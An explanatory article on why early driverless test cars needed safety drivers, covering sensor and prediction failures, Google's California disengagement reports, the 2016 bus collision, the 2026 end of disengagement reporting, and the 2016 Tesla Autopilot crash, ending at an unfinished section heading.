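# Why driverless cars needed a human ready to take over, and how they failed on unfamiliar situations

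## How a driverless car sees and decides, and what the person behind the wheel was for

In a driverless car, hardware and software do all the driving: steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system. Google started work on one in 2009, and by the mid-2010s Uber, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and the parts maker Delphi had their own programmes. Driver assistance, which carmakers were already selling, steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human remains the driver and has to keep watching the road.

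On public roads, the test cars of those years carried a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat whose job was to take control when the automated driving system failed. Google called this person a "test driver", and Uber used "vehicle operator". The failures that mattered most came from how these systems turn sensor readings into a decision to brake.

### Cameras, lidar, radar and a map

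The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport crashes, described Uber's 2018 test car in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. The car, a converted Volvo, had ten cameras, eight radars and one lidar on the roof, and it could drive itself only on roads that Uber had mapped beforehand. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, also uses cameras, radar, lidar and maps made in advance.

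A camera captures colour and fine detail, so it is the only one of the three sensors that can tell a red light from a green one. It is also good at telling kinds of object apart. It records how bright the scene is in each direction but not how far away things are, so software has to work out the distances. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of research data, lists poor measurement of distance and speed among the camera's drawbacks, along with poor performance in darkness and bad weather.

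Lidar measures distance directly by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their reflections. A reflection that returns after 400 billionths of a second came from something 60 metres away. Thousands of these measurements, taken in all directions, form a three-dimensional cloud of points. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) points out that lidar doesn't need the sun or street lamps because it supplies its own light. But there are gaps between the beams, which widen with distance. *AD$^2$* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving software, notes that dark or mirror-like surfaces return little light. Rain and fog also scatter the pulses.

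Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and rain largely undisturbed. It also measures speed from a single reading, because movement towards or away from the car shifts the frequency of the returning wave (the Doppler effect). This is least useful for detecting people crossing the road at a right angle, who most need to be noticed, because they have almost no speed towards the car. The picture is also too coarse for much classification, according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*. Metal returns a strong signal, but wood lets most of it through and pedestrians reflect it weakly. Uber's radars reached 180 metres ahead in a narrow 20-degree beam, or 65 metres in a wide one.

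Developers combine cameras, lidar and radar so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Much of the time this works, but it works less well when several of those weaknesses coincide. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates cameras poor both at night and in bad weather, lidar very good at night but poor in bad weather, and radar very good in both. So radar works best on a foggy night, but it is the least able of the three to tell a person from a post.

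The map supplies information the car would otherwise have to work out while driving. Waymo (2017) said that its maps included kerbs, lane markers, crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs, among other things, and that its cars found their position by matching sensor readings against the map rather than by GPS. Uber did much the same. Its staff drove each route by hand while the sensors recorded it, and the car afterwards used GPS only to find its position when the system was starting up. Such a map shows the road as it was on the day it was mapped. Uber's software could accommodate slight changes, but the map would not show that a construction crew had closed a lane that morning.

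### From the kerb to the brake

Waymo (2020) sums up the driving task in four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? The car uses its map and sensors to work out its position. The other three questions correspond to the software stages that engineers call perception, prediction and planning.

Take an invented case. A car is travelling at 20 metres a second, about 45 miles an hour, and a woman steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead. Perception starts with detection: the lidar returns a clump of points standing up from the road surface, the cameras pick out a shape, and the software records that something is there. Classification gives the thing a label, in this case "pedestrian". Tracking links the clump in this sweep of the lidar to the clump in the last one, and so builds up a tracking history, the record of where the object has been. Two positions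 a tenth of a second apart, 14 centimetres from each other, give a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second and a direction, which is into the road. (In practice the stages overlap, and tracking may begin before the label is settled.)

Prediction then estimates where she will go. Uber's software assigned each object a goal based on its label, and used that goal and the object's tracking history to generate several possible paths. Planning compares those paths with the car's own. If they cross, the software chooses a new path or a lower speed. Control, the last stage, carries out that choice with the brakes and steering.

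All this has to happen quickly. In 2018, Uber's software would brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 metres a second needs about 29 metres to stop. That leaves 31 metres, or a little over a second and a half, for everything from detection to planning. If the software takes two seconds, the car is 20 metres from the woman when it starts to brake, and it reaches her at about 25 miles an hour.

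Each stage works on the output of the stage before it, so an early mistake spreads. If detection misses her, the software cannot predict her movement or plan for it. The effect of a wrong label is less obvious. Suppose the software detects her promptly but labels her "other", Uber's label for unknown objects. According to the NTSB, the software assigned such objects no goal, treated their current position as permanent, and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's path. If she were one step off the kerb, beside the car's lane and walking towards it, the software would predict that she would stay where she was. The planner would keep the speed at 45 miles an hour, the correct response to that prediction, and the controls would hold it there, so the car would be on course to hit her even though every stage after classification had worked. The label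 "vehicle" would cause a different error, since the software would generally expect a vehicle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane, not across it.

### Things that fit no label

This kind of software learns from large numbers of images and lidar scans in which people have labeled the objects by hand as pedestrians, bicycles and so on. Training adjusts the software until its answers mostly agree with theirs. After that, it can only assign the labels it was trained on. A typical classifier gives every label a score and picks the one with the highest, so a horse, or a man carrying a mattress over his head, still gets one of those labels. Uber's software used vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for everything else.

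The label "other" keeps the software from misclassifying a mattress as a van, but does little to help it predict how an object will move. Bags, sofas, deer and people in unusual costumes move differently, so no single rule can predict where all of them will go next. Engineers can have the software assume that everything in the category will stay still, as Uber did, or that it could move anywhere, which would make the car slow down for every bin on the pavement. They can also add more categories, but these help only with objects that someone anticipated.

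Software can label an object correctly and still mispredict its movement. *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016), a *Fortune* report, gave two examples of why a safety driver might take control: a car coming the wrong way down the road, and a pedestrian or cyclist behaving erratically. Any decent classifier would recognise the wrong-way car as a car, but that label carries the expectation that it will go with the traffic. The software has a second or two to overturn that expectation using the car's tracking history.

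Each of these situations is rare, but there are very many kinds of them. An example with invented numbers shows why this makes testing difficult. If there were 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car met each kind once in a million miles on average, it would meet some odd situation about every 1,000 miles, which is often enough to matter. A fleet that drove 500,000 miles would have about 500 such encounters. But if the situations turned up at random, some kinds would repeat and about 600 of the 1,000 would not appear at all, so the engineers could not see how their software handled them. More driving would reduce that number, but real situations are not equally frequent, and the rarest will usually be the last to appear.

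Cars also meet unfamiliar situations when they move to new places. Chris Urmson, who directed Google's project, expected the rate of dangerous incidents to keep falling, but he warned that it could rise again as the cars moved into settings made harder by the time of day, the density of the road environment or the weather. Korosec rightly called this a big caveat, because a good record on the suburban streets where a car has practised is weak evidence that it will drive safely in a crowded city centre at night.

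### False alarms and missed detections

A driverless car's software is never certain about what it perceives, so someone has to decide how sure it must be before the car brakes hard. Requiring more certainty reduces false alarms, in which the car brakes for something harmless, but increases missed detections, in which it fails to brake for something dangerous.

The numbers in this example are invented. Over some months, a car meets 100 real hazards and 10,000 harmless objects, such as blowing bags, steam from a drain, or pedestrians who stop at the kerb. The software scores each one for how dangerous it looks. With a cautious threshold, the car brakes at a fairly low score, and with a lax threshold it brakes only at a high one.

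| | Cautious threshold | Lax threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real hazards the car brakes for | 99 | 90 |
| Missed detections | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 500 | 10 |
| Needless braking, as a share of all braking | 83% | 10% |

Under the cautious threshold, the software is right about 95% of the harmless objects, yet five out of six times that the car brakes hard, there is no hazard. Harmless objects outnumber hazards by a hundred to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real hazards. The lax threshold eliminates 490 false alarms, but the car fails to brake for nine more hazards. No threshold makes both kinds of error rare. Only better perception can do that, by giving bags and children scores that are further apart.

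False alarms can be dangerous as well as uncomfortable, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is likely to surprise the driver behind it. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these, but they suggest why a developer would worry about needless braking.

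With a safety driver to catch what the software misses, a developer can accept more missed detections in return for a smoother ride. Uber did this to some extent. Its engineers were concerned about false alarms, so they had the software hold back emergency braking for one second and relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. This approach is reasonable if the operator does catch what the software misses, but otherwise the car has more missed detections and no effective backup.

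### Who is driving

How much the person in the seat has to do depends on what the maker set out to build. The usual scale for this comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. Levels 2 to 5 are the ones that matter for the cars of this period. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) separates them by asking who does what:

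| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds if the system fails or reaches its limits | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, partial automation | The human driver | The human driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | A human, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5, full automation | The system | The system | Wherever a typical human could drive |

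Level 2 is driver assistance, while Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The limited conditions in the last column are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the makers built the system. For Uber's cars in Tempe, Arizona, it covered mapped urban and rural roads other than highways, at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, in most weather but not in heavy rain or snow. The software enforced only the map limit, by refusing to start anywhere else. The operator was responsible for keeping the car out of a snowstorm.

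At Level 3, the human may look away from the road but must be ready to take over, and the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after alerting the human to do so. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a human to take over, since its passenger may be asleep. When it cannot continue, it must reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The car might park on the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, or stop in its lane, which also meets the definition but can block traffic.

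The levels describe what a manufacturer intends a system to do. SAE says that no set of tests can establish a system's level conclusively, and that a Level 4 design in a test car is still Level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it. This is a sensible way to sort products, but it makes the level a poor guide to what a prototype can do. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, says that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. By that test, the safety driver in a Level 4 prototype was driving, with much the same duty to watch the road as the owner of a Level 2 car.

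### Two kinds of takeover

The system could hand control to the safety driver, or the driver could take it. California counted either kind of switch from automated to manual driving as a disengagement if it was related to a failure or to safety, and Google's fleet there reported many of both kinds.

A handover begins when the software detects a fault or a limit and alerts the person behind the wheel. In Google's cars, a red light came on and a chime sounded. Uber's cars gave an audible alert, and the amount of notice depended on the cause. The alert came early if the car was about to leave the mapped area, but if a sensor or the data-recording equipment failed, the car returned control at the same moment as the alert, without the several seconds' notice that SAE expects of a Level 3 system.

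A safety driver who sees something wrong can take over without an alert from the car, by braking, steering or accelerating. In Uber's cars, the driver could also push down a red knob on the centre console. These takeovers protect against errors of perception and prediction, which the software usually cannot detect itself. A broken lidar triggers a fault message, but the software gives no warning when it mislabels a clump of points from a working lidar. The Uber car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe one night in March 2018 reported no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip.

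So the safety driver had to spot a mistake that the car gave no sign of, perhaps within a second or two. A 2016 Tesla crash in Florida had already raised the question of whether people can watch that closely for hours while a machine drives well.

Once the person is out of the car, takeovers that the system requests are easier to replace than those in which the person notices a hazard the software missed. When the system detects a fault, it can bring the car to a stop, known as a minimal risk condition, instead of handing over control. Companies also employ remote assistants, who respond to the car's requests for help or suggest a path, usually without steering it. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 car stops for an object that seems too big to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to continue. The assistant could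 correct this false alarm because the car had stopped when it could not resolve the situation alone. When the software misses a hazard, it does not request help, so a remote assistant who waits for requests cannot replace a person watching the road, and the software has to be good enough to detect the hazard by itself.

### The promises for 2020

Around 2015 several companies expected to reach that point, or something like it, within five years. In January 2015 Urmson told Reuters that Google was talking to most of the world's large carmakers. The aim was to bring self-driving cars to market by 2020, according to Reuters' *Google partners with auto suppliers on self-driving car* (2015). In July, in Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), he said he was also motivated by making sure that his 11-year-old son would not get a driver's licence in four and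 a half years, that is, at the start of 2020.

Carlos Ghosn, the chief executive of Nissan, named the same year. "Our cars will be ready," he told reporters in May 2015, but he added that regulators would decide whether anybody could use them on the road (Kageyama, 2015). In October, Toyota announced a plan for automated highway driving by 2020 (Korosec, 2015).

These companies promised different things. Toyota's plan covered highways, a much narrower operational design domain than a city. Nissan planned to add features in stages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan's driverless car*: a traffic-jam assistant in 2016, lane changes on multi-lane roads in 2018, and city junctions without driver intervention before the end of the decade. The newspaper contrasted this with pilot projects for completely self-driving vehicles such as Google's, whose small prototypes had no steering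 wheel or pedals.

Google was also more careful than its target date suggests. In Detroit in January 2015, Urmson would not say when driverless cars would be on the roads in large numbers. He said the system had to be safe enough first. Claims Journal's *Google Expects Driverless Cars on Public Roads in 2 to 5 Years* (2015) reported a more modest goal of no longer needing his test team to pilot the cars.

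## Google's test fleet in California, 2014 to 2016

California gave outsiders their first way to check how close Google was to doing without test drivers. From September 2014, companies with a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) were testing self-driving cars on public roads. They had to have someone in the car ready to take over, and they had to report their disengagements. Google had lobbied against the reporting rule because it thought people could misinterpret the data, according to *In California tests, self-driving cars still need human help* (Pritchard, 2016). Reports from seven companies came out on 12 January 2016.

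Google's report covered autumn 2014 to November 2015. In that time its cars drove themselves for 424,331 miles, mostly around the company's headquarters in Mountain View, and had 341 reportable disengagements, or one every 1,244 miles. Pritchard calculated that an ordinary owner would have roughly ten a year, since the average American car covers about 12,000 miles annually.

In 272 of the 341 cases, the car detected a failure in its own technology and handed over control. In the other 69, the test driver took over for safety reasons without any alert. Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016), published a year later, explains that the cars ran thousands of checks on themselves every second. A handover usually followed a lost connection between the main and backup systems (for example, from a broken wire), an odd reading from the sensors that track the car's position and acceleration, or an anomaly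 in the steering or brakes. Most of these faults put nobody in immediate danger. Robohub pointed out that they did not generally lead to a collision when Google simulated what followed, and compared them to a human driver's brief lapses of attention, which are also usually harmless.

### What went wrong

Google also gave a cause for each disengagement. Here are the figures from its first report beside those from its second, which covers December 2015 to November 2016 and was filed under the company's new name, Waymo.

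| Cause | First report | Second report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception discrepancy | 119 | 20 |
| Software discrepancy | 80 | 51 |
| Unwanted manoeuvre | 55 | 30 |
| Hardware discrepancy | 39 | 0 |
| Reckless road user | 23 | 10 |
| Weather | 13 | 1 |
| Wrong prediction of others' behaviour | 8 | 6 |
| Construction zone | 3 | 2 |
| Emergency vehicle | 1 | 2 |
| Debris in the road | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 341 | 124 |
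| Miles driven in self-driving mode | 424,331 | 635,868 |

Perception errors were the largest category in the first report, at about a third of the total. Google's example was a car that treated overhanging branches as an obstacle. Its example of a prediction error was a car that wrongly predicted that pedestrians would jaywalk. Both are false alarms, but Google's cars also made more worrying mistakes. Pritchard mentioned trouble with seeing traffic lights and yielding to pedestrians, as well as traffic violations.

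The categories overlap, so the table is a rough guide at best. "Unwanted manoeuvre" describes what the car did, and the cause could have been a misread object, a bad prediction or a poor plan. Some of those 55 cases may well have been prediction errors, so the 8 in the prediction row is probably a minimum. "Software discrepancy" is even vaguer, and Robohub guessed that it might include times when a program crashed.

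Test drivers started only 69 disengagements in the first report, so the cars themselves must have flagged at least 50 of the 119 perception disengagements. Robohub presumed that these involved strange sensor data or seriously conflicting readings from different sensors. In the second report, Waymo listed ten perception discrepancies from January to June 2016, and the test driver took over in all ten. The cars detected another ten failures in those months, all of which Waymo attributed to software. Waymo may have changed how it classified disengagements. If it didn't, the perception errors that a car could detect had largly gone, and test drivers were catching the ones that remained.

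### Replaying the takeovers

When a test driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done otherwise. Google's engineers used a simulator to estimate this. The car recorded the circumstances of each takeover, and the engineers replayed them without the driver's intervention. The simulator predicted how the car would have behaved and where nearby pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles would have gone. It could also generate thousands of variations by slightly changing the timing, speed and angle of the car's movements and those of the people and vehicles around it.

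In 13 of the 69 driver takeovers in the first report, the replay ended with the car touching something. Two of these contacts were with traffic cones, and the other 11 were crashes. The car's behaviour caused ten of the contacts, made up of the two with cones and eight crashes for which Google held its own car responsible. Another road user was to blame for each of the other three crashes.

That is one prevented contact about every 33,000 miles, or one in a little under three years of ordinary American driving. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Pritchard that the rate was "not terribly high, but certainly not trivial". He thought it was hard to compare with the rate for human drivers, because even the best crash data leave out many unreported minor collisions. Urmson said that none of the cases had made the team feel they had just avoided a big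 wreck, but that the technology was "not quite ready yet". Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called Google's problem rate impressively low but still wanted a trained safety driver in the front seat.

Waymo calculated that nine takeovers in 2016 had prevented a contact, Harris reported in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Because the cars had driven 50% further than in the earlier period, the rate had fallen by more than half, to about one in 71,000 miles. The drop is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the risk per mile had been the same in both periods, chance alone would have put 13 or more of the 22 prevented contacts in the earlier period about one time in 18.

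The result also depends on the simulator's assumptions about how other people behave. If the simulated driver behind brakes when a real one would not, a dangerous lane change is counted as harmless. Google built the simulator, and outsiders could not check these assumptions.

### The failures that fell and the ones that didn't

The trend Google emphasized most was the increase in the average distance its cars drove between detected failures, from 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 miles a year later. By 2016 the average was about 14,000 miles.

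Some of this must be real progress, because engineers can find and fix broken wires and faulty sensors. But Google also chose how sensitive the checks were. It said it set the thresholds conservatively, so that the car would hand over control at the slightest doubt. Relaxing those thresholds would lower a company's disengagement rate even if the car were no better, and readers could not tell from the published figures whether the car had improved.

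Waymo's second report broke the rates down by who had started the disengagement:

| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | First report | Second report | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car detected a failure | 0.64 | 0.07 | 89% |
| Driver took over for safety | 0.16 | 0.13 | 19% |
| All | 0.80 | 0.20 | 75% |

Nearly all of the 75% improvement came from a drop in failures that the car detected itself. Test drivers started one in five disengagements in the first report and about two in three in the second. The disengagements that drivers started matter more to a company that wants to remove the driver, because they count the errors that the car missed. The drop in simulated contacts suggests that the most serious of these errors declined faster than the rest. Even so, the 75% improvement does not mean that Google was three quarters of the way to a car without a driver.

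Smith also wondered whether Waymo's cars could have dealt with any of the failures in the first row by reaching a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over, instead of handing control back. A count of handovers doesn't show whether they could have.

Google also reported how fast its drivers reacted. They took control 0.84 seconds after the alert on average in the first report, and 0.90 seconds in the second. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 9 metres in 0.84 seconds, so this is a good result. (Volkswagen reported one case in which the driver of a test Audi took more than 12 minutes. An Audi spokesman told Pritchard that he believed it was a software glitch, and possibly a false reading.)

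But response times were measured from the car's alert, so there are none for takeovers in which the driver spotted an error that the car had missed. The 0.84 seconds shows that trained drivers respond quickly to an alert, but not how soon they would notice an error without one, especially after hours in which nothing had gone wrong.

### The bus on El Camino Real

On 14 February 2016, a month after the first reports came out, one of Google's Lexus SUVs hit the side of a public bus in Mountain View. It was apparently the first crash a Google car had caused while driving itself. Google's cars had been in nine collisions since September 2014, and researchers at Virginia Tech had attributed each to the other driver.

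Google described the crash in a report to the DMV that several news outlets quoted. The Lexus was heading east on El Camino Real in the far right-hand lane and signalled to turn right on red into Castro Street, according to SiliconANGLE's *It had to happen eventually* (2016). It moved towards the kerb to make the turn, then stopped when sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path.

When the lights turned green, traffic in the same lane began to pass on the car's left. After a few cars had gone by, the Lexus started to move back towards the centre of the lane to get round the sandbags. The test driver saw a bus coming up behind in the left-hand mirror but did not intervene, because he or she expected it to slow down or stop, according to the passage quoted in Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car got in the first accident that was truly its fault*. The bus did neither, and the car's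 left front struck its right side with the car moving at 2 miles an hour and the bus at 15, the Associated Press (2016) reported.

Nobody was hurt. The crash damaged the car's left front wing and wheel and one of the sensors on the driver's side, according to B&T. KQED reported that a tow truck took the Lexus away and that the bus passengers had to get off, though they barely seem to notice the impact in a video.

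The car's perception seems to have worked, but its prediction was wrong. It detected the sandbags and stopped for them, and it had registered the bus, since B&T reported that both the car and its test driver had predicted that the bus would let the car through. When a lane is wide enough for two vehicles side by side and one of them is half out of it, there is no clear rule that both drivers will follow. Each has to guess whether the other will give way, even if they know what the other vehicle is and how fast it is going.

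Google made much the same point in a statement that The Robot Report published. The company said the bus driver had probably expected the car to stay where it was, and called the crash "a classic example of the negotiation that's a normal part of driving". It accepted some responsibility because the collision would not have happened if its car had not moved.

The comparison with human drivers is fair, but it also shows a limit of relying on a safety driver. The driver's judgment helps only when it differs from the software's. Here both predicted that the bus would yield, so the driver did not take over to prevent the crash. The simulator could have contained the same error. If the driver had braked in time, and the engineers had replayed the moment with a simulated bus that slowed for merging cars, the replay would have shown no contact.

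The crash also barely affected the figures that California was collecting. Harris found that none of the disengagements in the 2016 reports resulted in an accident. The bus collision, the year's best-known prediction error, happened because nobody disengaged, so it did not change the disengagement rate. It became known only because California separately required accident reports. In the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016), John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog argued that police should also attend every crash involving a robot car and that the companies should have to publish all technical data and video.

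### The other companies

Google drove over 90% of the miles in the first round of reports, and the other companies' figures were far worse. The mileages below come from a Consumer Watchdog article.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
| Volkswagen | 14,945 | 260 | 57 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
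| Mercedes-Benz | 1,337 | 967 or 1,031 | 1 to 2 |
| Bosch | 935 | 625 | 1.5 |
| Tesla | Not stated | 0 | Unknown |

Published totals for that year differ. The Consumer Watchdog article gives 2,704, the sum of its own list, which has 967 for Mercedes-Benz. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving cars aren't ready yet* lists 1,031 for Mercedes-Benz and otherwise the same numbers, for a total of 2,768. A third published total, 2,894, matches neither list. The discrepancy matters little in practice because a sum of these numbers has no useful meaning.

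In the 2016 reports, nine companies recorded a total of 2,578 disengagements, which Harris converted into a rate of about one failure every three hours. Bosch accounted for more than 1,400 of these, in three vehicles that covered 983 miles. Waymo drove more than 95% of all the miles and had fewer than 5% of the disengagements. Harris's rate therefore reflects the performance of a few Bosch cars more than the state of self-driving technology.

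Tesla reported no disengagements for 2015 and 182 in 550 miles for 2016. Nearly all of the 182 occurred in four cars over one long weekend in October, and Harris suggested that Tesla might have been filming a promotional video. BMW, Ford and Mercedes-Benz each drove less than 1,000 miles. Smith took the combination of few miles and many disengagements as a sign that engineers were occasionally borrowing a car to collect data for a particular project. If so, these companies were using their test permits quite differently from Google, whose testing was closer to a rehearsal for a public service.

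Cruise, a start-up that General Motors had bought, was the only other company with a large general testing programme. Its cars drove under 5 miles in June 2015 and more than 2,000 in September 2016, while its disengagements fell from over 500 per 1,000 miles to under 3. Uber does not appear in the reports. It gave up its San Francisco pilot when continuing would have required a permit, and tested in Arizona and Pennsylvania, where companies did not have to report disengagements.

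### What the numbers can't compare

Bosch's disengagement rate in 2016 was thousands of times higher than Waymo's. Much of the gap comes from how each company decided what to count, so it is not a reliable measure of how much safer Waymo's cars were.

The DMV required companies to report only detected failures and takeovers that safe operation "requires". It explained at the time that this wording would spare them from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". Waymo's cars switched in and out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year. Drivers took over to smooth the ride, ease traffic, or because they had a small doubt about a cyclist ahead. The DMV let the companies decide which of these takeovers were required for safety.

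According to Harris, Waymo reported a driver's takeover only if a replay in its simulator showed that the car would have done something unsafe. This is a sensible way for engineers to choose which cases to study, but it is a flawed public measure, because a company whose simulator used a less strict standard for what counts as unsafe would report fewer disengagements. A company without a simulator might report every takeover and appear much worse.

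*California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, a commentary on the 2016 figures, noted that city streets with pedestrians are much harder than motorways, and that drivers and companies differ in how much doubt justifies a takeover. Most of Google's California miles were on suburban streets, and experts Pritchard spoke to said the testing had typically taken place in good weather. Urmson had warned that harder settings could push the rate up again.

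Journalists rank companies by disengagement rate every year, which also gives companies an incentive to test less safely. A company that cared about its rank could tell its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would improve its rate but make its testing more dangerous. Waymo wrote that it did not aim to minimise disengagements in testing, and rightly told its drivers to take over whenever they felt it necessary.

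These objections apply much less to comparisons of one company's record over time, so long as its roads and counting rules stay the same, and Google's figures are most useful for such comparisons. The slow fall in driver takeovers is informative because Google had no reason to exaggerate it and applied the same kind of review in both years.

### Causes across the industry

Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), researchers at the US Department of Transportation, later studied the reports of all the companies together. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, they sorted the companies' descriptions of their disengagements in 2022 and 2023 by the part of the driving task that had gone wrong.

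| Where the problem lay | Share of disengagements with a known cause |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction | 24% |
| Planning | 21% |
| System (hardware and software faults) | 17% |
| Perception | 17% |
| Control | 11% |
| Localisation (finding the car's own position) | 9% |
| Nothing to do with the automated driving system | 1% |

Within these groups, the most common problem was wrongly predicting how another road user would behave or move. This was followed by inaccurate object detection, motion planning problems, mismatches with the map, and hardware problems. The human driver started 86% of the disengagements, in some cases as a precaution.

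In Google's first report, perception made up 35% and prediction 2%. Comparing those figures with the later study's can't establish that the cars' perception improved and left predicting people's behaviour as the harder problem, though that may be partly true. Google's "unwanted manoeuvre" category probably included some prediction errors, and the later study covers many companies on different roads, with categories the researchers created themselves.

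The descriptions were also poor, and their detail varied widely because the DMV had never given companies a list of causes to choose from. Only 4% of the reports contained a distinct description, so companies were mostly repeating stock phrases. If a company with many disengagements repeats a phrase that mentions prediction, prediction ranks higher in the table. Khan and colleagues noted that their categories mostly describe what the system did badly, and rarely the root cause.

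A study they reviewed had a worse version of the same problem. It covered September 2014 to November 2018, when companies reported 159,840 disengagements in about 3.7 million miles. Its researchers excluded around 147,000 of them because they came from two companies that had described every takeover by a person only as "operator takeover". They also removed others, including planned tests and cases with no identifiable cause, which left 5,731 to analyse. Human drivers had started three quarters of those.

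### The end of the disengagement report

California no longer requires disengagement reports. In February 2026 the DMV published what should be the last full set, covering more than 9 million test miles in the twelve months to November 2025. In its announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports had never covered cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers, so they already left out a lot of driving as paid driverless rides grew.

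New rules followed on 28 April. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV wrote that it had removed disengagement reporting because the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It said the old rule made companies report any deactivation, including routine ones, but the DMV had written its definition of a disengagement to exclude those. A fairer complaint would be that companies had applied the definition so differently that nobody could tell which takeovers were routine.

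The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists several narrower kinds of data that companies must give the DMV in place of the old reports. They must report the miles they drive and every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour, and the type of object the car's software identified as the reason. Braking counts as hard when the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This data should reveal many of the false alarms that disengagement reports missed because nobody took over.

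The closest replacement for a disengagement is a "system failure" and the test driver's response to it. Companies must report these failures monthly, starting 120 days after the rules take effect, and describe the cause of each in plain language. The California DMV also requires companies to report them "irrespective of the results of simulations", which closes the gap that Google's method had opened.

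What counts as a failure is less clear. The rules define it as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases of degraded performance. Companies can choose the actions of other road users as a cause, which suggests a fairly broad reading. But a company could reasonably argue that a system has not malfunctioned if it has no fault and only predicts another driver's behavior incorrectly.

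If the test driver on El Camino Real had doubted that the bus would yield and had braked, the old rule would have required Google to report the takeover only if it judged that safety had required it. Under the new rule, Google would have had to report it to the DMV only if it accepted that the car's wrong guess about the bus was a malfunction. There would have been no collision to report, and no hard braking either, since stopping from 2 miles an hour reduces a car's speed by less than 1 metre per second.

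## A Tesla on Autopilot in Florida, 2016

The car in this case was a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver assistance package that Tesla had released in October 2015. It was not driverless, and the owner was supposed to watch the road throughout. Google's test cars also relied on a person, but that person was a trained employee rather than the car's owner.

Autopilot's two main functions together made it a Level 2 system. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a chosen speed and slowed the car behind slower traffic, and Autosteer kept the car in its lane. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which worked whether or not Autopilot was on.

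### Seven seconds on US-27A

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, 40, was driving east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, on his way from one job to the next. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from data the car recorded. He had been on the road for 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them. At 4:34 he raised the cruise speed to 74 miles an hour, nine above the limit, and did not touch the controls again.

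A truck coming the other way turned left across Brown's side of the road. The car hit the side of the trailer 1 minute 51 seconds after his last input and went underneath, which tore off the roof. It travelled another 277 metres, through two fences, and broke a utility pole. The airbags deployed only after that. Brown died, and the police cited the truck driver for failing to give way.

Neither Brown nor the car braked or steered to avoid the truck. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and investigators found no mechanical fault. A crest in the road limited the view, but from the top of it the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, did its own reconstruction and reported in its *ODI Resume* (2017) that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds.

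A car travelling at 74 miles an hour covers about 230 metres in seven seconds. If Brown had braked at 7 metres per second squared, the limit in Uber's software, he would have needed about 78 metres to stop. He could have watched the truck for more than four seconds before braking and still stopped before reaching it.

Early reports claimed that Brown was watching a film. Mays (2017) noted in *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released* that a witness who waited at the scene for an hour or more saw and heard no sign of one. The NTSB found no evidence that Brown was using his phone or laptops, though damage made the results inconclusive for the phone and one laptop. It concluded that he was not paying attention but could not determine why.

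### Why the car didn't brake

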